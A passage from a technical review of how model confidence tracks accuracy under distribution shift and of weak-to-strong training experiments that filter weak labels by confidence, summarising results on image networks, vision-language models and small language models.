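| AlexNet | 80.7% | 51.3% | 82.8% | 72.7% | 0.021 | 0.214 |
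| ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 92.6% | 81.2% | 0.026 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1% | 50.1% | 92.5% | 83.9% | 0.084 | 0.338 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3% | 61.3% | 95.4% | 86.7% | 0.041 | 0.254 |

ResNet-50 lost 30 points of accuracy but only 11 points of confidence. The pattern held on four other datasets, and in all 22 combinations of network and dataset, confidence fell by less than half as much as accuracy. The losses were smallest on iNaturalist, where the task was to name the biological order of a plant, animal or fungus. On species outside the 3,427 they had trained on, the networks lost 7 to 13 points of accuracy and 2 to 4 points of confidence.

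Size made little difference. The 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets have almost identical figures, and ViT-B/16, which is newer and larger than either, has the worst calibration. But all five networks have fewer than 100 million parameters, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of sizes.

#### Comparison with corruption at equal accuracy loss

Confidence might fall less than accuracy whenever a network loses this much accuracy, whatever the cause. To check, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to photographs of the familiar subtypes. They chose the strength of each corruption so that it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes had. For example, if blur lowered accuracy by 25 points at one strength and 35 at the next, they estimated the confidence at a 30-point loss as halfway between the confidences at those two strengths.

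| Dataset | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to new subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Average | 17.3 points | 9.9 points |

Corruption also leaves the network overconfident. On ImageNet-25, it lowered accuracy by about 30 points but confidence by only 18.6. New subtypes leave the network even more overconfident. The iNaturalist result is the least certain because only three kinds of corruption could be matched. Most of the others lowered accuracy more than the new species did, even at their weakest.

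#### Ranking and the detection of new subtypes

The ranking of answers by confidence also got worse. ResNet-50's error-detection AUROC on ImageNet-25 was 0.931 for familiar subtypes and 0.783 for new ones. The AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on four of the five datasets and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate among kept answers on ImageNet-25 rose from 1.1 to 19.6 percent. Part of that increase was unavoidable, because 39.3 percent of answers on new subtypes were wrong and even a perfect ranking would give an average of 9 percent. A random ranking would give 39.3 percent.

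A filter would still remove many errors at an AUROC of 0.783, which is higher than any value Shen found for the stated confidence of small language models. But the ranking is weakest on the new subtypes, which would account for about four fifths of ResNet-50's errors in a pool with equal numbers of familiar and new subtypes.

A researcher might try to find the new subtypes and treat them separately. Su and colleagues tested whether the network's own outputs could identify them. The network was less confident on an input from a new subtype than on one from a familiar subtype 72 percent of the time on ImageNet-25 and 56 percent on iNaturalist. Chance is 50 percent. A confidence threshold that flagged 5 percent of the familiar inputs flagged only 12 to 16 percent of the new ones on the three larger benchmarks derived from ImageNet, and 6 percent on iNaturalist.

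The distance from the nearest class centre in the network's internal representation scored 45 percent on ImageNet-25, which is worse than chance. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on broad categories learns to represent all the subtypes of a category in a similar way, so a new subtype ends up among the familiar ones. The atypicality correction proposed by Yuksekgonul and colleagues uses essentially the same distance as its score for images, so it would probably not lower confidence on these new subtypes.

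#### What temperature scaling and pretraining repaired

Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes lowered ResNet-50's ECE on new ones from 0.217 to 0.178 for ImageNet-25 and from 0.193 to 0.083 for iNaturalist. When Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on gold labels for the new subtypes, ECE on those subtypes fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. But that temperature was too high for the familiar subtypes, where ECE rose to about 0.10. Applying it only to new subtypes would require knowing which inputs belonged to them, and would not restore the lost ranking within those subtypes.

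Pretraining also helped when Su and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-25 test with a ResNet-50 that had first learned to distinguish 1,000 specific object classes. The difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes fell from 0.192 to 0.128. The accuracy loss was about the same, at 28 points, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. Distance from the nearest class centre also became useful, ranking new subtypes as more unusual than familiar ones 75 percent of the time.

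The contrast with corruption nearly disappeared in the pretrained network, where confidence fell by 0.52 points on new subtypes and 0.56 points under corruption for each point of accuracy lost. The insensitivity to new subtypes therefore seems to come partly from training only on a few broad labels. This is an important limit on the result, because a language model used as a weak supervisor is pretrained on a large amount of varied text before fine-tuning.

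Variety in the training data also mattered. ResNet-50 had trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 96.0 percent on new kinds. It had trained on just three kinds of big cat, and its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 5.3 percent on new kinds, with an ECE of 0.81. "Cat" was a separate category, which may explain many of these errors. Across the 25 categories, the model tended to be much less overconfident on new subtypes when it had trained on more subtypes of the same category (a rank correlation of −0.82).

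Su and colleagues then kept the number of training photographs per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to four. ECE on new subtypes fell from 0.325 to 0.258, and accuracy on them rose from 26.1 to 45.8 percent. If ECE was roughly confidence minus accuracy, as in their main experiments, average confidence also rose, from about 59 to 72 percent. More variety apparently improved calibration by raising accuracy more than confidence.

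### Two small vision-language models in poor light

Broad pretraining does not guarantee that confidence will fall when accuracy does. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, two models with about 2 billion parameters each that answer questions about images. For each of 100 food photographs, the models chose the name of the dish from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate phone-camera faults, at three strengths each. Ferdous measured confidence both as the average probability of the tokens in the answer and as a number stated by the model.

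The results for Qwen2-VL include these:

| Photographs | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Reduced to 15% resolution and enlarged | 92% | 8 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Moderately dark | 92% | 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Very dark | 22% | 78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

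The AUROC for clean photographs is weak evidence because it depends on a single wrong answer. The rows with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and in all of them token probability separates right answers from wrong ones well. Stated confidence does so much less well and hardly varies, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM gave a readable confidence number for only one of five trial questions, even with the best prompt Ferdous found. The test is narrow because it uses one prompt per model, chosen from three, but the results agree with the findings of Shen and of Hobelsberger and colleagues for text.

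In the darkest photographs, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 points, but its average token probability fell by only 5.7 points and its stated confidence by 2.9. The low AUROC on these photographs is partly unavoidable, because random guessing would get 25 percent right and the model's few correct answers were probably mostly luck. The more serious failure is that confidence stayed high. If it had fallen to about 0.25, a confidence filter applied to a pool of good and dark photographs would have dropped nearly all the answers to the dark ones.

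Ferdous measured the ranking separately for each condition, so it is uncertain how many of those answers a filter would keep in practice. If confidence varies little among good photographs, even a fall of 5.7 points might give most dark photographs lower confidence than the good ones.

SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97 to 42 percent in the darkest photographs. That is still well above chance, so some of its answers must have drawn on information in the image. Yet its token probability barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, because a confidence threshold would come too late.

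Recalibrating Qwen2-VL on clean photographs worsened its calibration on dark ones. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, where its stated confidence was typically 0.90 and its accuracy was 0.99. A temperature of 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.99, which is consistent with the reported drop in ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, the same temperature increased ECE from 0.650 to 0.756, because it raised confidence on all the photographs, including these, where the model was wrong 78 percent of the time.

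### Why calibration error sometimes falls

Initial underconfidence can also make a model look better calibrated as its inputs get worse. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones in *Beyond Overconfidence*. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 95 corrupted versions of those photographs (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths) and two collections of new photographs.

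As corruption increased, accuracy fell in both the older and the recent networks, but ECE rose in the older ones and fell in the recent ones. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, ECE also rose in the older networks, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell in the recent ones, by 0.022 to 0.037.

This finding is consistent with that of Ovadia and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. The recent networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.094. Harder inputs lowered accuracy more than confidence in all the networks, which made calibration worse in the overconfident ones and brought confidence closer to accuracy in the underconfident ones. The following made-up figures show the effect of a change of inputs that lowers every model's accuracy by 15 points and its confidence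 by 7 points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Gap before | Accuracy after | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Underconfident | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Underconfident, then recalibrated | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | +0.08 |

The second model's calibration improves even though its confidence responds no better to the change than the first model's. The last row shows that recalibration can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 0.034 on the most strongly corrupted photographs.

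Starting confidence explains why ECE can move in opposite directions, but not why the networks start out differently. Training probably matters more than architecture. Both studies tested ConvNeXt, in different sizes. Su and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, and it was overconfident even on familiar subtypes, with 95.4 percent confidence and 91.3 percent accuracy. Hekler and colleagues used one pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection of photographs, and it was underconfident. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differed, with 25 categories in one and 1,000 in the other.

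The type of shift also differs. Hekler and colleagues tested networks on corrupted and newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes the networks were trained on. Su and colleagues used images from ImageNet-22k that showed classes their networks had never seen. The recent networks in Hekler and colleagues' tests had already seen many of these classes during pretraining.

On ImageNet-A, the second collection of new photographs, the recent networks' ECE remained stable while the older networks' calibration deteriorated sharply. But the photographs were chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 was one of the older networks in the comparison. That selection partly explains ResNet-50's poor result, as it does when a model is tested on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

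The recent networks lost their advantage after fine-tuning on a specialised task. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several of them to classify photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs. ECE rose with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attributed the earlier robustness to training, especially extensive pretraining on similar images, although they did not vary pretraining by itself. A weak supervisor fine-tuned on a small set of gold labels is more like the skin-lesion networks than the ones tested on ImageNet.

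None of these results shows whether the recent networks ranked their errors better, because the measurements concern the size of the probabilities.

### Small language models on unfamiliar text

Su and colleagues' experiment did not involve language models and has no close equivalent in text, but some studies that tested fine-tuned language models on new sources found the same kind of overconfidence. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports one of the clearest cases, for a classifier that distinguishes machine-written from human-written text. The study tested it on 10,000 passages from ten domains, leaving each domain out of training in turn. The classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.95 to 99.4 percent of the passages, but only 69 percent of those answers were right, so discarding answers below 0.95 would have removed almost none of the errors.

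#### Names in filings, news and tweets

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on small language models. The researchers trained models to find the names of people, organisations and places, using about 1,000 sentences from American companies' financial filings, and tested them on more filings, financial news and tweets on general topics. A weak supervisor does something similar when it learns from gold labels in one source and labels another.

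One model was BERT, an older language model that assigns a class to each word. The other was the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which listed names in a fixed format. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing right names from wrong ones.

| Model and confidence score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, class probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5, likelihood of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
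| Qwen2.5, likelihood of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5, agreement across five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The scores that ranked errors best on filings declined the most on other text. BERT also shows that ranking can get worse while calibration does not. From filings to news, its ECE fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.071, while its AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.633. Its average confidence fell along with its accuracy, but its confidence in individual names became a poor guide to which were wrong, a problem that ECE alone would not have revealed.

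Zheng and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of the whole output fails because most of the output is formatting. Once the model has learned the format, it assigns brackets and quotation marks a probability close to 1 whatever the source. For example, if a 20-token output contains a two-token name, each of whose tokens has a probability of 0.5, and every other token is certain, the length-adjusted likelihood is 0.93 for the whole output and 0.5 for the name alone. On tweets, the average length-adjusted likelihood of whole outputs stayed above 0.9 even when the names were wrong.

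Among Qwen2.5's scores, agreement across samples had by far the lowest ECE, at 0.10 to 0.12 on all three sources. But on news and tweets, the names with the highest agreement were correct less often than those with somewhat lower agreement. The model tended to mistake prominent capitalised words for names, and it did so in all five samples. A filter that kept only unanimous answers would have selected for this mistake.

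Filtering still helped. When the researchers kept only the 60 percent of names with the highest likelihood, the share that were right rose from 40.5 to 56.4 percent on filings, from 30.7 to 40.8 percent on news, and from 30.8 to 42.7 percent on tweets. The gains were fairly similar, but most of the names kept from unfamiliar text were still wrong.

Results on filings were more impressive for whole sentences. Fewer than 2 percent of the most confident 40 percent contained an error, compared with 34.3 percent of all sentences. Many of these sentences probably had no names, in which case the model only had to extract nothing to be counted as correct. On tweets, about 95 percent of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores could be used to select a usefully large set of correct ones. The tweets are an extreme test because they differed from the filings in topic, period and labelling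 procedure as well as style.

A larger model did not clearly rank its errors better. Zheng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 once in the same way, and it extracted names much more accurately than the smaller model. The likelihood of the name had an AUROC of 0.729 on news and 0.638 on tweets, compared with 0.690 and 0.721 for the smaller model.

#### Separating a new source from harder questions

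Some of the apparent effect of unfamiliar text on calibration may be due to difficulty. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, the easier part of a collection of school science questions. The model's ECE was 0.065 on new questions of the same kind, 0.183 on the harder ARC-Challenge and 0.254 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

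Fine-tuning the model directly on ARC-Challenge still left its ECE there at 0.172. On SciQ, another set of science questions, ECE was 0.067 after training on ARC-Easy and 0.064 after training on SciQ itself. In these two cases, training on a different dataset barely increased ECE. The model was about equally overconfident on hard questions whether or not it had trained on similar ones.

Its confidence barely moved with either change. If the model was overconfident throughout, the published figures imply an average confidence of about 99 percent on ARC-Easy, where accuracy was 92.8 percent, and about 97 percent on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 72.1 percent. Longer training worsened calibration in several models, whose ECE was lowest early in training and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. A training method that keeps the model's probabilities close to those early ones roughly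 halved ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Because these measurements cover only calibration, they don't show whether the ranking improved.

An older study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), compared the larger and smaller versions of five models. The larger versions tended to have slightly higher ECE on familiar text but lower ECE on text from new domains. Minderer and colleagues found the same reversal in image networks tested on corrupted images. In both studies, the larger models were also more accurate on the changed inputs, so their lower ECE may not mean that their confidence adjusted better to the change.

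#### Models without training on the task

The image results probably carry over best to classifiers and language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of gold labels. They apply less clearly to a language model that labels data from a prompt alone, because without a labelled training set for the task, nobody can say exactly which inputs are out-of-distribution for it.

A small model's confidence may also have less room to get worse when the inputs change. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested models with 20 and 30 billion parameters that judged whether programs were correct. Their confidence ranked errors almost equally well when the programming languages changed, with AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.643 for one model and 0.542 and 0.536 for the other. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better on the languages they had trained on, with AUROCs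 of 0.761 and 0.774, but fell to 0.668 on other languages. The models' own confidence was stable mainly because it was already weak before the languages changed.

Kapikiran and colleagues found similar stability in a smaller model. Ministral 3B's P(True) score had an AUROC of 0.57 on TruthfulQA, 0.67 on broad academic questions and 0.65 on medical entrance-exam questions. Its accuracy was about 35 percent on the first two sets and 20 percent on the medical questions. The results come from different question sets rather than a controlled change of inputs, but they show no sign that specialised subjects make the ranking worse.

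Even if the ranking is stable, the kept labels can still be unreliable. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong medical answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.65. Dropping the less confident half of the answers would then raise the share of correct labels from 20 percent to only about 27 percent.

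## Weak-to-strong experiments that filter labels by confidence

A filter can raise the share of correct labels without improving the student, for example if it also removes the inputs the student could have learned the most from. Several research groups have tested this by training strong students on filtered weak labels. Few of the studies report all three outcomes that matter: the share of kept labels that are correct, the student's accuracy, and the kinds of input the filter removed.

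### Performance gap recovered

The experiments follow the design of Burns and colleagues, which compares three accuracies on the same test questions: that of the weak supervisor ($w$), that of the strong student trained on its labels ($s$), and that of the same strong model trained on gold labels ($g$), known as the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{g - w}$$

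If the weak supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 70 percent, and that of a strong model trained on gold labels is 80 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 1 if the student does better than the model trained on gold labels.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unstable when the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor's accuracy. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used a supervisor that solved 5.8 percent of a set of math problems and a strong model with a ceiling of 7.4 percent. Filtering raised the student's accuracy only from 6.2 to 6.5 percent, but PGR rose from 0.24 to 0.43.

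Studies also define the share of the gap recovered differently. The gap usually runs from the supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues start it from the strong model's accuracy before training. In one of their tests, the supervisor scored 43.1 percent, the strong model before training 73.8, the student 74.7 and the ceiling 81.2. The student recovered 12 percent of the gap by their definition and 83 percent by the usual one, so it is safer to compare accuracies.

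### Agreement across reworded prompts

Guo and Yang ran an early test of a confidence filter. Their supervisor answered several versions of each question. For multiple-choice questions, a simple program changed the order of the options, and for math problems GPT-4o reworded the text. They measured how much the answers varied by their entropy,

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of versions that received answer $k$. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0. If two versions get the answer 10, two get 5 and one gets 2, the entropy is 1.05, and five different answers would give 1.61. Guo and Yang kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

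The filter raised the share of correct labels among those it kept. On all four datasets, labels with higher entropy were steadily less likely to be correct. The study does not break down the discarded half by difficulty or topic.

The effect on the student is harder to judge, because every version of a kept question went into the training set, which made the filtered set larger than the original. Guo and Yang therefore also trained students on a sample of the filtered set that was the same size as the original. When Llama 2 7B supervised Llama 2 13B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the student's accuracy was 0.444 without filtering, 0.446 with the sample and 0.500 with the full filtered set, so almost all of the gain came with the larger set. But with Mistral 7B as the student, accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.509 without filtering to 0.458 with the full set, and stayed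 at 0.509 with the sample.

The table gives the change in student accuracy, in percentage points, from filtering at equal size.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | −1.2 | +0.6 | +5.5 | +0.8 |
| MMLU | +0.2 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | +14.1 | +8.2 | +19.9 | +16.0 |
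| GSM8K (math problems) | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Outside ETHICS, the average gain is about 0.9 points. On ETHICS, students trained without a filter scored 6 to 23 points below their own supervisors. Filtering closed most of this gap, but the varied prompts may have contributed. Guo and Yang also tried a method that keeps every question and gives more weight to answers that recur across versions. At equal size, it raised accuracy on ETHICS by 2 to 10 points. On MMLU, it brought Llama 2 13B to 0.480, compared with 0.446 from filtering. The study did not train a student on all the reworded prompts with no filter and no weights, a comparison that would have separated the effect of filtering from that of the varied prompts.

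### Confidence compared with random selection

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a more controlled test, selecting the same number of labels with each method. Random selection served as a baseline for how much the student learns from the supervisor's labels without a filter. One confidence score was the length-adjusted likelihood of the supervisor's answer. They also trained a separate predictor to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is correct.

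The first group of tests, called "world knowledge", consists of five sets of multiple-choice questions on science and social situations. The figures are average accuracies in percent. The supervisor was OLMo2 1B for the OLMo2 students and Qwen3 0.6B for the Qwen3 students.

| Student | Untrained | Random | Confidence | Predictor | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
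| OLMo2 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Confidence filtering beat random selection by 0.1 points on average and never by more than 0.4. The filter may have failed to raise label purity, or the student may have gained little from purer labels. The study reports no purity figures for confidence filters, but the results for the predictor make the first explanation more likely.

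On one of the five sets, OpenBookQA, training on the most confident labels lowered OLMo2 13B's accuracy from 65.4 to 55.4 percent. Training on randomly selected labels lowered it to 54.2 percent, while gold labels raised it to 80.0 percent.

The confidence score worked better when the supervisor's prompt included five worked examples. Students then scored an average of 1.5 points higher than with random selection. The examples may also have improved the supervisor's answers, because the model chooses its answer from the same likelihoods. Keeping only the questions on which two different supervisors agreed gave an average gain of 0.2 points.

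#### Mathematics

The mathematics experiments drew training problems from OMNI-MATH, a set of mostly competition-level problems, and tested students on problems from the American AIME competition. Reinforcement learning rewarded students for matching the weak label. Across four pairs of Qwen3 models, the likelihood filter changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.1 points compared with random selection. Filtering by the supervisor's stated confidence did slightly worse than random selection in all four pairs. The random baseline was stronger than usual because the number of problems drawn from each difficulty level depended partly on the supervisor's accuracy at that level.

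These results are weak evidence about filters, because Qwen models can improve in this kind of training even when the rewards carry little information about correctness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MATH, an easier collection of competition problems, with Gemma 3 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B. They kept 500 of about 7,500 labels. The student scored 45.8 percent before training, and after training it scored 43.0 percent with random labels, 41.3 with the likelihood filter and 44.2 with stated confidence. The test had only 500 questions, so the differences among these last three scores could be due to chance. With the predictor, the student reached 51.1 percent, close to the 51.7 percent it reached with gold labels.

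#### Chess

Confidence helped more on chess puzzles, where the model must name the best move. The figures are again percent accuracies with the same two supervisors.

| Student | Random | Likelihood | Stated confidence | Predictor | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2 7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2 13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
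| Qwen3 0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The likelihood filter beat random selection by 2.7 points on average, although most of the Qwen3 gain came from one student. Stated confidence did about 1 point worse than random selection, consistent with the poor ranking Shen found for it.

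The chess set-up favoured filtering by confidence in two ways. The supervisors had trained briefly on 10,000 gold-labelled puzzles, and such training improved the ranking of labels by confidence in the experiments by Xie, Liu and Yao. The puzzles they then labelled came from the same source, so the inputs were familiar.

### A correctness predictor and its limits

The predictor is a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activation at the final token of the answer, a list of numbers that summarises the question and answer together. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on questions with gold labels from one source, then used it to filter labels from another source without further gold labels.

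On the world-knowledge questions, the predictor's student scored close to the student trained on gold labels. The difference between them was not statistically significant in five of the eight tests, and the predictor's student was better in one and worse in two. However, OpenBookQA alone accounts for about four fifths of the predictor's 5.8-point advantage over confidence filtering for OLMo2 13B.

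That result is open to question because the predictor may have seen gold labels for some of the questions it later filtered. It was trained on MMLU's training set of about 100,000 questions, some of which come from ARC and OpenBookQA. For labels from OLMo2 1B, its AUROC was 1.00 on OpenBookQA and above 0.99 on the science question sets ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. Such near-perfect scores are surprising when the supervisor gets only a third of the OpenBookQA questions right.

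SciQ and SocialIQA are probably a fairer test. Purity was 92 percent on SciQ and 76 percent on SocialIQA with labels from OLMo2 1B, and 98 and 91 percent with labels from Qwen3 0.6B. These are large improvements, since the supervisors' accuracy on the two test sets was between 39 and 71 percent. But the predictor's students scored only about 1 point more than those trained on the most confident labels.

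Purity also varied in mathematics. It was 0.69 for labels from Qwen3 1.7B on OMNI-MATH and 0.95 for labels from Gemma 3 1B on MATH. OMNI-MATH's harder problems probably explain part of the difference, but the supervisors also differed, and the filter used on MATH was stricter, keeping about 7 percent of the pool compared with 15 percent on OMNI-MATH.

The predictor needs gold-labelled questions in the same format as the pool. On chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was 0.556, so a researcher could not rely on it for a new task in an unfamiliar format.

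### The loss of hard examples

A supervisor gets a smaller share of hard questions right, so even a perfect filter, which removes only the wrong labels, would remove a larger share of hard questions than of easy ones. A real filter also drops some correct labels on hard questions and keeps some wrong ones. The OMNI-MATH experiment, with Qwen3 1.7B as the supervisor, shows the combined effect for the correctness predictor.

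| Difficulty rating | Problems in pool | Problems kept | Share kept | Purity of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 71% | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 2% | 21% |

The two hardest groups make up two thirds of the pool but only an eighth of the kept set, and about four in five of their kept labels were wrong. The overall purity of 69 percent therefore mostly reflects easy problems.

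#### Stricter thresholds

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how the threshold of a confidence filter changes all three outcomes. Small chat models supervised large models that had no instruction training, with Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 7B supervising DeepSeek 67B. The small model solved each problem ten times, writing out its reasoning, and its confidence was measured by how often the ten answers agreed.

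Purity rose steadily with the threshold, while the average difficulty of the MATH problems in the training set fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the smaller topics also shrank. Counting and probability, for example, fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent of the problems.

The table shows the accuracy of the students, in percent.

| Minimum agreement | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K |
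|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 62.4 |
| 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 | 79.4 | 68.7 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 | 80.3 | 71.1 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 22.6 | – | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| Gold labels | 33.2 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 75.7 |

(The paper's text gives 18.2 for Llama 3 on MATH without a filter, but the PGR it reports fits only the 27.2 in its results table.)

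A well-chosen threshold helped in all four cases, by 4 to 9 points. On the easier GSM8K problems, every threshold was better than none. On MATH, students trained with strict thresholds did worse than those trained with no filter. For DeepSeek this happened at every threshold from 60 percent up, while Llama 3 did best at 70 percent. The DeepSeek supervisor solved only 11.4 percent of the MATH test problems, so few of its answers can have been both unanimous and to hard problems. A researcher without gold labels could not have known which threshold to use.

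Shi and colleagues attribute the decline at strict thresholds to the loss of hard problems and rare topics. But the training sets also became smaller, and they did not compare the filtered sets with random subsets of the same size, so either cause could explain the decline.

#### Returning the discarded questions

To remedy this, the researchers add a second stage. The student from the first stage answers the discarded questions, and they keep the answers on which its samples agree. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on these answers and the data kept in the first stage. The best results were 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than the best from the first stage. Returning the discarded questions without filtering the student's answers gave no improvement.

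These comparisons use the best of many threshold combinations, and the results are less consistent across individual combinations. For Llama 3, the second stage improved on the first in all 16 combinations on GSM8K but in only 4 of 15 on MATH. The MATH test had 500 problems, so chance differences of a few points are likely.

Shi and colleagues also ran a larger test on 5,000 MATH problems with the DeepSeek models. After a first filter at 30 percent agreement, the second stage changed accuracy from 20.0 percent to between 19.5 and 21.3 percent. After a stricter first filter at 50 percent, it raised accuracy from 16.8 percent to between 18.4 and 20.5 percent. The second stage helped more when the first had discarded more questions. This result supports the view that the discarded questions were valuable, but it too could reflect the size of the training set.

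#### Controls for difficulty in chess

The chess experiments are better controlled because every training set had 50,000 puzzles. The correctness predictor chose puzzles with lower difficulty ratings than random selection or the confidence filters did. To test whether the easier puzzles explained its advantage, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of ratings, keeping purity close to that of ordinary random selection. They also replaced the weak labels on the predictor's puzzles with gold ones.

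| Training set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles with the predictor's ratings, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Predictor's puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Predictor's puzzles, gold labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, gold labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

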